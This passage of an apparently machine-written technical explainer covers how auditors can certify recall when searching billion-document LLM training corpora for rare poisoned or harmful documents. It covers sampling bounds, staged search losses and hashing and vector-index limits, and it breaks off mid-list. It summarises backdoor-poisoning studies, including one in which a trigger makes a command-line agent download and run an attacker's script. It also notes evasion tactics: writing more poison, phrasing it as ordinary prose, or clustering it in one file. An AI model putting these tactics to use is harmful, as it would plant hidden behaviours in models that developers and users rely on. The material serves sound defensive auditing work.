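# Recall guarantees when searching huge corpora for rare influential items

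## What a recall guarantee says and why a few hundred documents matter

Developers train large language models on corpora that can contain billions of documents, with much of the text collected from the public web. Safety auditors may be looking for only a few hundred of these documents, such as pages that an attacker planted, instructions for making a weapon, or examples that push a model towards an unwanted persona. Nobody can read a billion documents, so auditors search with software and read a small part of the results. *Recall* is the share of the target documents that the search found. A *recall guarantee* is a claim that recall reached a stated level, with a limit on the chance that the claim is false. An auditor might claim to have found at least 90% of the planted pages, using a procedure that produces a false claim at most one time in twenty.

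### How few documents can matter

Earlier work on poisoning (planting documents in training data to change a model's behaviour) mostly assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an impractical amount of text, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

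Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt. Here the behaviour was producing nonsense after the trigger phrase. The team measured perplexity, roughly how improbable each token of the output is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack kept working even as their share fell more than twentyfold.

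The same pattern held when the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. It also held in fine-tuning, where raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These backdoors are narrow, though. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, calls them "low-stakes behaviors" in its summary and leaves open whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor.

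Later evidence on whether poisoning survives post-training is mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoor making a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script survived clean post-training. The effect was weak with 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. In a single training run, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of test prompts. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoning taught models to prefer one named entity over another, but most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning. The larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15% of it, while a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40%. Post-training may remove a general preference more easily than a trigger tied to a fixed response.

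If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, it depends on how many a filter misses. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a filter with 60% recall would remove 150 of the 250 poisoned documents and leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects the filter can write 1,000 documents, and the filter then needs 90% recall to leave the same 100. Against 10,000 documents, it needs 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall". The 250-document result alone doesn't require that much, but their conclusion is fair when attackers can easily write more poisoned documents.

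### Counting what was found and what was missed

An audit starts with a *corpus*, the set of documents to be searched, and a *predicate*, a yes-or-no question about each document. Examples of predicates are "Does this page contain the trigger phrase followed by gibberish?" and "Does this page explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen?", although two careful readers may answer the second differently. A *target item* is a document for which the true answer is yes. The search divides the corpus into a *candidate set*, the documents it selects for closer review, and an *excluded pool*, the rest.

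Suppose a corpus of one billion documents holds 250 target items, the number that was enough in the poisoning experiments. The auditor does not know how many target items there are, or whether there are any. A search selects one million documents, including 200 of the target items.

| | Target items | Other documents | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidate set | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Excluded pool | 50 | 998,999,950 | 999,000,000 |
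| Whole corpus | 250 | 999,999,750 | 1,000,000,000 |

The measures that auditors use are ratios and counts from this table:

- Recall is 200 out of 250, or 80%.
- *Precision*, the share of the candidate set that consists of target items, is 200 out of 1,000,000, or 0.02%. Low precision makes review expensive, but it loses nothing.
- *Prevalence*, the share of the whole corpus that consists of target items, is one in four million.
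- The *missed count*, the number of target items in the excluded pool, is 50.
- The *elusion rate*, the share of the excluded pool that consists of target items, is 50 out of 999,000,000, or about one in 20 million.

Before any review, the auditor knows only the right-hand column. Reading the whole candidate set reveals the 200 influential documents in it, but the number outside it, 50, stays unknown, and so do the total of 250 and the recall.

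An elusion rate of one in 20 million does not show that a search worked well, because target items are so rare here that even a poor search has a low elusion rate. Suppose a much worse search also selects one million documents but catches only 25 of the target items. Its recall is 10% and it misses 225 items, yet its elusion rate is about one in 4.4 million. A search that found no target items would still have an elusion rate of one in four million. In all of these cases, an auditor who drew 10,000 documents at random from the excluded pool would have a more than 99% chance of seeing no target items.

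The relation between the two measures is

recall = 1 − (elusion rate × size of excluded pool) ÷ (total target items),

and the division at the end does the damage when target items are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give a milder case. If 1% of a corpus is relevant and an audit certifies that the missed items amount to at most 0.5% of the corpus, the certificate supports a recall of only 50%.

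To convert elusion to recall, an auditor also needs information about the total number of target items, which reading the whole candidate set provides. If that reading finds 200 items, recall is at least 200 ÷ (200 + U), where U is an upper limit on the number missed. A *required recall* (the level a procedure promises to reach) of 90% therefore allows at most 22 missed items among 999 million documents, an elusion rate so low that certifying it takes a very large random sample. If the corpus contains no target items, recall is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but a limit on the missed count still makes sense. For poisoned documents, such a limit is arguably the better guarantee anyway, because the model trains on whatever the filter misses.

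### Where the chance lies

Auditors write δ for the *failure probability*, the stated chance that a guarantee is false. A δ of 5% has to refer to something that could have come out differently, and similarly worded guarantees can differ in what that is.

The randomness behind δ may come from the audit sample. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's version for a finite corpus, the documents, their true labels and the search are all fixed. The auditor draws documents uniformly at random from the excluded pool, labels them and computes an upper limit on the number of target items missed. Here δ is the probability that the sample contains so few target items that this limit falls below the true number. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the target items are spread through the pool, so an attacker cannot change the odds by choosing where in the pool to hide poison.

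The guarantee does require the search to be final before anyone looks at the sample's labels. An auditor who sees a miss and repairs the search needs a fresh sample to certify the repaired version. The labels must also be right. The main theorems assume that the *oracle*, the human or model whose label the auditor takes as the truth, makes no mistakes.

The randomness may instead come from how an index was built. Auditors turn each document into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts usually lie close together, and then search for the neighbours of a known bad example. An *approximate nearest-neighbour index* returns most, but not necessarily all, of the vectors closest to a query. In one classical design, locality-sensitive hashing, the builder picks random functions that tend to put nearby vectors in the same bucket, and each query searches only its own buckets. *On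 the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) states the standard guarantee that if some stored vector lies within a set distance of a fixed query, the index returns a vector within a somewhat larger distance with probability at least 1 − δ. When the index wrongly returns nothing, the result is a false negative. The probability is over the random choice of functions when the index is built, so a query that fails will fail again if repeated on the same index.

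For an audit this leaves a good deal open:

- The standard guarantee promises one near vector, and an auditor wants all of them.
- It holds query by query. At a δ of 1%, a thousand queries may bring ten failures.
- It holds for queries chosen without regard to earlier answers, whereas auditors naturally follow up one hit with a search for more like it. Kapralov and colleagues built an algorithm that uses the answers to steer towards a query on which the index fails. Under mild conditions on the data it needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where random querying needs a number proportional to 1/δ itself.

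That last result is a worst case, since an auditor is not trying to break the index, but the ordinary proof still stops applying once the auditor uses one answer to choose the next query. *CoveringLSH* (2015) gives a stronger guarantee for binary vectors, a hashing method with no false negatives within a set radius. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) gives an index that, with high probability, is correct for all possible queries simultaneously, but it needs more storage and answers queries more slowly. Both guarantees concern only distance, so even an index that works perfectly will miss a poisoned page whose vector lies far from every query the auditor tries.

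Vendors and benchmarks usually report something weaker, an average over test queries. Their "recall" is the share of a query's true nearest neighbours that the index returned, not the share of target items found. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness*, tuned two widely used indexes, ScaNN and DiskANN, to return nine of the ten true neighbours on average for a public set of search questions. DiskANN returned none of the ten for 4.8% of the questions, and ScaNN returned none for about 0.9%. The researchers propose reporting the fraction of queries that reach a minimum recall. This is more informative, but it still describes only the test queries, and an audit's queries may be nothing like them. A query about an odd, rare kind of document could easily be one for which the index returns no true neighbours. Kuffo and colleagues (2026), in *ANN Search*, also found that the index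 with the best neighbour recall was often not the one that did best in tests on practical tasks.

### A chain in which losses add up

Careful reading of every document would cost too much, so a search of a billion documents runs in stages, each cheaper per document than the one after it:

1. Someone writes the predicate.
2. An index or a text match pulls out documents that might satisfy it.
3. A cheap model gives each of these a *proxy score*, an estimate of how likely it is to be a target item, and drops the ones below a cut-off. The rest form the candidate set.
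4. Human reviewers or a stronger model read the candidates and label them.
5. A certification step, usually a random sample of what the search left out, measures how much the earlier stages lost.

If the index returns 240 of the 250 target items, the scoring model keeps 200 of those, and the reviewers recognise 190, the stages have recalls of 96%, 83% and 95%. None of these is alarming, but overall recall is their product, 76%. The ten documents that the reviewers wrongly rejected join the excluded pool, which raises the number missed from 50 to 60.

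Later stages cannot recover documents that an earlier stage missed. The scoring model never receives the ten documents that the index failed to return, so a better scoring model would not help with them. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, a model trained on the candidate set cannot learn from them either. Only a new search of the whole corpus can recover them. People often quote the accuracy of the final reviewers, but even excellent accuracy at that stage is very little evidence of high recall.

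Certification does not detect a predicate that is too narrow. Souly and colleagues used gibberish, which is easy to describe. Hu and colleagues wrote much of their poison as ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note on a routine fix, which mentions that a certain file path now triggers a download. If the predicate covers only gibberish, that note is not a target item, so the audit does not count it as missed. True and certified recall can then both be 100% while every such note remains in the corpus.

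Writing the question more broadly helps with prose like this but produces a larger candidate set. Some harm, however, comes only from documents in combination. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models, poisoned examples with little effect by themselves created a backdoor once clean, contrasting examples were added. A predicate applied to one document at a time cannot capture this interaction. When an influential example has no readable sign of its influence, auditors have to look for its effect on the trained model.

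## Sampling the documents the search left out

In the running example, the 50 missed documents lie in an excluded pool of 999 million that nobody has read. Lawyers call a random sample from such a pool an elusion sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari worked out what can be concluded from such a sample about the number of missed documents, and how much a better-designed audit could improve on it. When a few hundred target items are spread over a billion documents, even a modest guarantee requires labeling millions of documents, and no method of choosing which ones to label reduces that number by much.

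### Why reading the candidates is not enough

Suppose an auditor has read all one million candidates and labelled each one correctly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that these labels cannot limit the missed count. Their proof compares two possible situations:

1. In one, the excluded pool contains 50 target items.
2. In the other, the documents, the candidate set and the labels on the candidates are the same, but every document in the excluded pool is a target item.
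3. The auditor has labelled only candidates and so has exactly the same evidence in both situations. Any rule for computing an upper limit from that evidence must behave the same way in both.
4. A valid rule gives a correct limit with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true labels are. When the whole pool consists of target items, a correct limit is at least 999 million.
5. The rule must therefore give a limit of at least 999 million, with the same probability, when only 50 items are missing.

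The auditor knew that limit before reading anything. Unlimited unlabelled text does not help either, because the auditor in the proof can already see every document in the pool.

An auditor could rule out the absurd case of a pool made up entirely of target items by assuming something about the corpus, for instance that target items resemble one another. The guarantee would then depend on that assumption, and someone who plants documents can write them to violate it. Labeling a random sample of the pool makes the assumption unnecessary.

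The sample has to cover the documents dropped at every stage of the search. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of research papers, sampled only papers that its reviewers had excluded. A second reader checked 122 of the 591 excluded papers and found seven that belonged in the survey. From this the team estimated that about 21 more remained among the 469 unchecked papers, for a recall of 98.6%. As the team notes, that figure covers only papers that its searches had returned. An audit of a training corpus would have the same gap if it sampled the documents that the scoring model rejected but not those that the index never returned.

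### What a sample without hits proves

Suppose the auditor labels n documents from the pool and finds no target items. If the elusion rate is p, a single random draw avoids the target items with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 would come up empty only about once in 23,000 tries, an example from *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many documents meet a criterion. After an empty sample, a rate of 1% is therefore hard to believe. The auditor takes as the upper limit the rate at which an empty sample still has probability δ:

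p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ) ÷ n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a δ of 5%, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The rule is familiar in medicine, where a trial without a single complication does not show that a treatment is safe. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 applies only at 95% confidence. *SignalCount* uses 90%, for which the constant is 2.3.

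Certifying an elusion rate of at most 1% takes 299 labels without a hit, and certifying 0.5% takes 598. Samples of this size are useful when target items are common. In the running example, however, the 250 missed items are one in four million of the pool's documents, and 3 ÷ n does not fall that low until n is about 12 million.

If the sample contains hits, the auditor finds the highest elusion rate at which n draws would produce that many hits or fewer with probability at least δ. This rate is the Clopper–Pearson bound, computed directly from the binomial distribution. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call it exact because it is valid at every sample size, without the usual normal approximation. The true chance of error can be somewhat below δ.

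Auditors don't label the same document twice, so they sample without replacement and the number of hits follows the *hypergeometric* distribution. The binomial distribution would apply if they returned each document to the pool before drawing the next. Under the hypergeometric distribution, the upper limit is the largest number of missed documents for which the probability of getting the observed number of hits or fewer is at least δ.

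With no hits, this has a simple form. A sample of n₀ documents from a pool of N₀ leaves out any particular missed item with probability 1 − n₀/N₀. It leaves out all of m missed items with probability at most (1 − n₀/N₀)^m. Setting this equal to δ gives the sample size:

n₀ = N₀ × (1 − δ^(1/m)).

If a sample of that size contains no target items, the auditor can certify that the search missed at most m − 1 of them.

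The hypergeometric and binomial methods give nearly the same limit when the sample is a small part of the pool. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, 300 labels without a hit from a pool of 70,000 sentences give a limit of 853 missed sentences by the hypergeometric method and about 855 by the binomial, at a δ of 2.5%. The results differ widely when the sample is a large part of the pool. Ruling out even one missed document among 999 million takes about three billion draws by the rule of three, three times the pool, but 949 million documents by the hypergeometric formula. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) collects bounds and sample sizes for the general case, which are hard to find in a consistent notation.

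All of these formulas require the auditor to draw documents individually. Large corpora are stored in many separate files, and drawing a few files and labeling everything in them can make the sample much more likely to contain none of the missed documents. If all 250 missed documents are in one file, a random 1.2% of the files has a 98.8% chance of containing none of them, whereas a random 1.2% of the documents has only a 5% chance.

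Veterinary researchers have the same problem when they sample animals from herds. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the usual correction, which multiplies the sample size by a *design effect* of 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of animals sampled per herd and ρ measures how alike animals in one herd are. With 1,000 documents per file and a ρ of only 0.05, the auditor would need about 51 times as many labels. The correction also depends on a good estimate of ρ, and an attacker can make that estimate wrong by putting all the poison in one place.

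### Why recall needs a denominator

The same limit on the number of relevant documents missed can imply very different levels of recall, depending on how many the search found. An ACEDS article for legal reviewers, *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, compares two searches that each leave 100,000 documents unread. (TAR is technology-assisted review, in which software ranks or sorts documents for lawyers.) In each case, a sample of 383 unread documents contains five relevant ones, so between about 400 and 3,000 relevant documents remain. If the search found 30,000 relevant documents, recall is between 91% and 99%. If it found 4,000, recall is between 57% and 91%.

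An auditor who has not read every candidate can sample the candidate set too, a method that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the two-pool design. A lower limit L on the number of target items in the candidate set then replaces the number found. With U as the upper limit on the missed count,

recall ≥ L ÷ (L + U).

Either limit may be wrong, so the auditor must divide δ between them before seeing any labels. Recall rises with the number found and falls with the number missed, so using the lowest number found and the highest number missed that the limits allow gives a valid bound, the lowest recall consistent with both limits.

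In the worked example, the search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The auditor labels 500 of those and finds 100 relevant ones, which gives a lower limit of 4,983 relevant sentences in the candidate set. The auditor also labels 300 sentences from the pool of 70,000 that the search left out and finds none relevant. With 95% confidence, the search therefore missed at most 853 relevant sentences, and recall is at least 85.3%. One relevant sentence in the pool sample would raise the limit on the missed count to 1,287 and reduce the certified recall to 79%. Two would reduce it to about 75%.

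Sampling the candidate set makes little sense when target items are as rare as in the running example. Only 200 of the million candidates are target items, so a sample of 500 would probably contain none, and L would be zero. Reading all the candidates takes a million labels, less than a tenth of what the pool requires.

An auditor could sample the whole corpus instead of the excluded pool, but some of the labels would go to candidates, which cannot include missed items. Matching the limit in the worked example would then take 431 labels instead of 300. When the pool is 99.9% of the corpus, as in the running example, sampling only the pool saves almost no labels.

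### No audit can do much better

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that choosing each document based on earlier results can only slightly reduce the number of labels an audit needs. They consider audits that try to rule out m or more missed items, and they set two requirements. When m or more items are missing, the audit must have probability at most δ of wrongly certifying that fewer than m are missing. When none are missing, it must certify that fewer than m are missing with probability at least 1 − β. Without the second requirement, an audit could satisfy the first by never certifying anything.

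Any such audit, however adaptive, must label on average at least

(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

documents from the excluded pool when nothing is missing. The proof hides a random set of items from the audit:

1. Run the audit on a pool with no target items, and let T be the number of pool documents that it labels. All of their labels are negative.
2. Now pick m documents from the pool at random, independently of the audit, and suppose that these are target items after all.
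3. Each document in the pool belongs to the hidden set with probability m/N₀. The chance that the audit labelled any hidden item is therefore at most T × m/N₀.
4. If the audit labelled none of them, every label it received is unchanged. It would have chosen the same documents, stopped at the same point and issued the same certificate, which would now be false.
5. On the pool with no target items, the audit issues a certificate with probability at least 1 − β. With the hidden set in place, it therefore issues a false one with probability at least 1 − β − (m/N₀) × (average T). Validity requires this to be at most δ, and rearranging gives the bound.

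Adapting to earlier labels can't help here because every label is negative, so the audit has no differences between labels to respond to. Labeling every candidate wouldn't change the result either, since the hidden items are all in the pool.

With β and δ both at 5%, ruling out 250 missed items in a pool of 999 million takes at least 3.6 million labels on average. A simple random sample takes 11.9 million, so a better audit could reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about 3.3. Ruling out a single missed item takes at least 899 million labels, compared with 949 million for a simple random sample, so the largest possible reduction is about 5%.

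The theorem applies to guarantees that hold wherever the missed items are. An auditor with a useful score for each document can draw suspicious documents more often, a method called importance sampling. This can give a sharper estimate when there are misses and the score tends to be higher for them, but the lower bound for a pool with no misses still applies. Dividing the pool into groups and sampling each separately is also valid, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a bound that adds up the limits for the groups. If there are no hits, though, dividing the pool raises the limit on the elusion rate. With two equal halves and n labels split evenly between them, the limit is about 7.4 ÷ n, compared with 3 ÷ n for the undivided pool.

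### What the running example would cost

Suppose a better search of the same billion documents also selects one million candidates, and reading them all turns up 240 target items. The auditor then samples the 999 million excluded documents, finds no target items and reports at 95% confidence. The prices below assume $0.001 per machine label, the cost of having a capable model read a 1,000-token document at $1 per million tokens.

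| Missed count certified | Labels needed, with no hits | Recall certified | Assumed cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 249 or fewer | 11.9 million | 49% | $11,900 |
| 60 or fewer | 47.9 million | 80% | $47,900 |
| 26 or fewer | 105 million | 90% | $105,000 |
| 12 or fewer | 206 million | 95% | $206,000 |
| 2 or fewer | 631 million | 99% | $631,000 |
| None | 949 million | 100% | $949,000 |

Human readers would be too slow. At one minute per document, one person would need about 100 working years to label 11.9 million documents, and the result would still not rule out that the search had missed more than half of the target items. At the assumed machine price, a company that trains large models could afford even the 95% certificate, but that certificate requires labelling a fifth of the pool. Labelling the entire pool would cost less than five times as much and would find the missing documents,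 whereas the sample only puts an upper limit on how many there are.

Labels can be far cheaper than this. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) describes labelling 23.6 billion web documents, averaging about 1,000 tokens each, by subject, type and quality. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did the labelling in about 90,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $180,000, or less than $8 per million documents. Labelling the whole excluded pool at that rate would cost under $8,000. But if a model this small can recognise the target items, it should be part of the search, where it can score every document. The audit then needs a better and more expensive oracle to find what the small model missed. All the figures in the table assume an oracle that makes no mistakes.

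They also assume that the sample contains no hits, which becomes unlikely as the sample grows. Suppose the search missed ten items, for a true recall of 96%. A sample of 11.9 million documents has an 89% chance of containing none of the ten. A sample of 206 million has only a 10% chance, so an auditor who planned for the 95% certificate would usually fail to obtain it, even though true recall is above 95%. The auditor could plan for some hits, but would then have to label about 83% of the pool for an even chance of obtaining the certificate. In the smaller sample, a single hit would raise the limit on the missed count from 249 to 396 and lower certified recall from 49% to 38%.

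Absolute proof that a region is free from a disease would require testing every animal with a perfect test, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out. In practice, animal-health authorities choose a level of infection to rule out, called the *design prevalence*, and a sample large enough to detect infection at that level with the stated confidence.

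An auditor looking for poison could decide how many missed documents to tolerate based on the harm they could do. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor. Certifying that at most 100 remain requires labeling 29 million sampled documents without finding any poison, which costs $29,000 at the assumed price. For an attack of that kind, this bound is more useful than a recall figure, and it costs much less than certifying 95% recall. It offers no protection against an attack that needs fewer documents.

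### Fixing the search before opening the labels

Suppose the sample contains three target items, and the auditor adds those three documents to the candidate set by name. A second count of the same sample then gives zero hits, and the formula gives the best possible certificate, yet the search is as bad as before at finding everything else. A sensible repair would catch more than three documents, but the auditor could not use the old sample to estimate how many more, because the repair was designed to fit it.

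Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore separate design from certification. The auditor may build and tune the search in any way, using any labels set aside for that purpose. Both the search and the rule for computing the certificate must be final before anyone opens the certification labels. The audit may still use earlier labels to choose its next document, provided the rule was proved valid beforehand. Even learning only that the search failed gives information about where target items are, so a search redesigned after that needs a new audit. The old labels can be used to design the next version.

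In a second round, the auditor draws a fresh sample from the documents the repaired search excludes. The resulting certificate, taken alone, is valid at its stated δ. But if the auditor keeps repairing and sampling until a round passes, the overall chance of certifying an inadequate search can exceed δ. If five inadequate searches in a row each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

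*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes legal review teams that resume work whenever a sample of the documents left out contains a relevant one, and stop at the first sample that contains none. This makes them more likely to stop when a sample, by chance, makes the search look more complete than it is, a distortion known as sequential bias. *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues) describes the same bias when developers keep training a classifier until its estimated performance first reaches a target.

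One remedy is to plan the rounds in advance and divide δ among them. The auditor might allow 2.5% for the first round, 1.25% for the second, and half as much for each later round, so the total never exceeds 5%. To rule out 250 missed items in a pool of 999 million, the first round then requires 14.6 million labels instead of 11.9 million, and the second requires 17.4 million.

A less strict practice is to disclose the repetition. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that replaces identifying details in documents. Its developers froze each version and tested it once on a new set of documents. They acknowledged that continuing until a set passes is itself a stopping rule. They announced in advance that the seventh set would be the last and that they would publish the result, and they did so although the tool missed some of its thresholds.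 Because they did not correct for repeated testing, each result supports a claim about one version only.

An auditor may instead want to extend a sample from an unchanged search, perhaps because the first ten million labels were almost enough. Recomputing the ordinary limit after each batch has the same bias. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) provides limits that the auditor can check after every label. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the limits are correct at once, so the auditor can stop at any point.

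In this method, the auditor gives every possible missed count a starting weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each label, and rules out a count when its weight falls to δ times its starting value. The guarantee holds for any starting weights chosen without looking at the data, but the choice affects how many labels are needed. With equal weights, ruling out 250 missed items takes about 81 million labels without a hit. Weights that favour low counts can reduce this to about 15 million, compared with 11.9 million for a sample of fixed size. The auditor can check the results repeatedly while the search is frozen, but the method does not make old labels valid for a repaired search.

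The auditor can list several versions of the search beforehand, each adding documents to the candidate set of the one before, and choose among them later. Dividing δ equally among the versions makes all of their limits valid together. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, three versions select 15%, 30% and 38% of a corpus, and 300 documents sampled from each version's excluded pool are labeled without a hit. The certified limits on missed items are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the corpus. An auditor who will accept at most 1% missed can choose the version that selects 30% without weakening the guarantee. The number of labels needed per version grows slowly as the list gets longer. Certifying an elusion rate of at most 1% takes 299 labels for a single version and 528 for each of ten.

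If the auditor also fixes the limit in advance, δ doesn't need to be divided. The auditor tests the version with the largest candidate set first, moves to smaller ones, and stops at the first failure. Smaller candidate sets never miss less, so once one version misses too much, all the later ones do too. The auditor can issue a false certificate only if the first inadequate version passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

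## Exact matching, hashing and nearest-neighbour indexes

Certifying high recall afterwards takes many labels, so auditors have good reason to lose as few target documents as possible earlier on. The first losses happen when a program searches the whole corpus for possible target items. The program can look for exact text, hash documents so that near-copies are grouped together, or look up a query's neighbours in an index of vectors. These methods differ in which items they are guaranteed to find.

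### Exact string search

If the predicate is literal, such as "Does this page contain the trigger phrase?", a program that checks every page finds every target item, so recall is 100% and δ is zero. To avoid rereading the corpus for each new phrase, engineers can build a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list. In a corpus of a trillion characters, a binary search takes about 40 comparisons to find the first occurrence in the list and another 40 to find the last.

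Exact matching finds only the exact string. A doubled space, line break, HTML tag or look-alike letter from another alphabet inside the phrase causes a miss. Auditors can normalise the text first, for example by removing tags and extra spaces, but they have to anticipate each variation.

Exact matching has zero recall for paraphrases. An auditor who knew the trigger phrase in the experiments by Souly and colleagues could find all 250 poisoned documents with one search. To find the programmer's notes that Hu and colleagues planted, the auditor would have to know or guess a string in them, such as the file path.

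Ranking by keywords is less strict than exact matching, but it also does poorly when a document uses different words from the query. BM25, a standard method, scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, using 46 short documents about what people like and questions such as "Who likes apples?" They then replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, a model that compares vectors instead of words, fell by 38.9%.

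### MinHash and banding

MinHash finds documents that are copies of each other with some editing. It works as follows:

1. Break each document into *shingles*, overlapping runs of, say, five words, and treat the document as a set of shingles.
2. Define the similarity s of two documents as the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either. This is the *Jaccard similarity*.
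3. Pick a random hash function, which gives every shingle a random number, and keep only the smallest number for each document.
4. Repeat with 100 hash functions, so that each document has a signature of 100 numbers.
5. Cut the signatures into b bands of r numbers each. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band.

Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s. Among all the shingles in either document, each is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two minimums agree exactly when both documents contain that shingle. A whole band therefore agrees with probability s^r, and all b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of catching the pair is

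1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With r = 5 and b = 20, this curve rises steeply around a similarity of 0.55. Splitting the same 100 numbers into 50 bands of two also catches pairs that are much less similar.

| Similarity | Caught with r = 5, b = 20 | Caught with r = 2, b = 50 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 47% | over 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.0006% | 12% |

The bottom row shows that higher recall brings more false matches. If a billion unrelated pages each have a similarity of 0.05 to a known bad page, 20 bands of five return about 6,000 of them, and 50 bands of two return about 118 million.

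These probabilities come from the random choice of hash functions, so they hold for any fixed pair of documents, whatever the text.

The method can fail badly when a harmful passage is a small part of a page. If a page of 1,000 shingles contains a 50-shingle passage word for word, its similarity to the passage is 0.05, and 20 bands of five have about one chance in 160,000 of catching it. Splitting pages into short overlapping pieces and hashing each piece largely solves this problem. Splitting does not help with the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, which shared little besides the trigger phrase. Hashing one of them would not lead to the others, but an exact search for the phrase would.

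### Locality-sensitive hashing

Kapralov and colleagues stated the standard guarantee for locality-sensitive hashing, of which MinHash is one case. Other versions work on vectors. They need random hash functions that give two vectors the same value with probability at least p₁ if they are near each other and at most p₂ if they are far apart, with p₁ larger than p₂. For vectors of zeros and ones, reading a randomly chosen coordinate works, because similar vectors agree in most coordinates.

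A single function separates near from far poorly, so the builder combines many:

1. Join c functions together, so that two vectors share a bucket only if all c values agree. A near vector lands in the query's bucket with probability at least p₁^c and a far one with probability at most p₂^c.
2. Choose c so that n × p₂^c is about 1, where n is the number of vectors. The query's bucket then holds about one far vector on average.
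3. Build t such tables, each with fresh functions, and look in the query's bucket in every table. The chance of missing a particular near vector is at most (1 − p₁^c)^t.
4. Setting this chance to δ gives t ≈ n^ρ × ln(1/δ), where ρ = ln(1/p₁) ÷ ln(1/p₂).

Because the exponent ρ is below 1, a search can examine far fewer than n vectors. The number depends on how well the hash functions separate near vectors from far ones. For a billion vectors, a δ of 5% and a p₁ of 0.9, the index needs about 70 tables if p₂ is 0.5, but more than 50,000 if p₂ is 0.8.

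An auditor who examines everything in the buckets, rather than stopping at the first near vector, finds each near vector with probability at least 95%. To find all 250 vectors in a group with that probability, the auditor can reduce the miss probability for each to 0.02%, which takes just under three times as many tables.

Many versions guarantee only that the returned vector's distance from the query is at most, say, 1.1 times that of the true nearest neighbour. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (Loh and Lee, 2026) describes a collection of image vectors in which, for 92% of queries, the 100 nearest vectors were all within 1.1 times the smallest distance. For those queries, an index could miss the nearest vector, return any of the other 99, and still satisfy the guarantee.

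### How graph indexes search

Many vector databases use graphs instead of hash tables. Each vector has links to a limited number of others, and a search follows the links towards the query. Two well-known designs are HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) and Microsoft's DiskANN. The basic search is the same in both:

1. Put a starting vector in a queue of fixed length.
2. Take the vector in the queue that is closest to the query and that the search has not yet scanned. Compute the query's distance to every vector it links to, and add those vectors to the queue.
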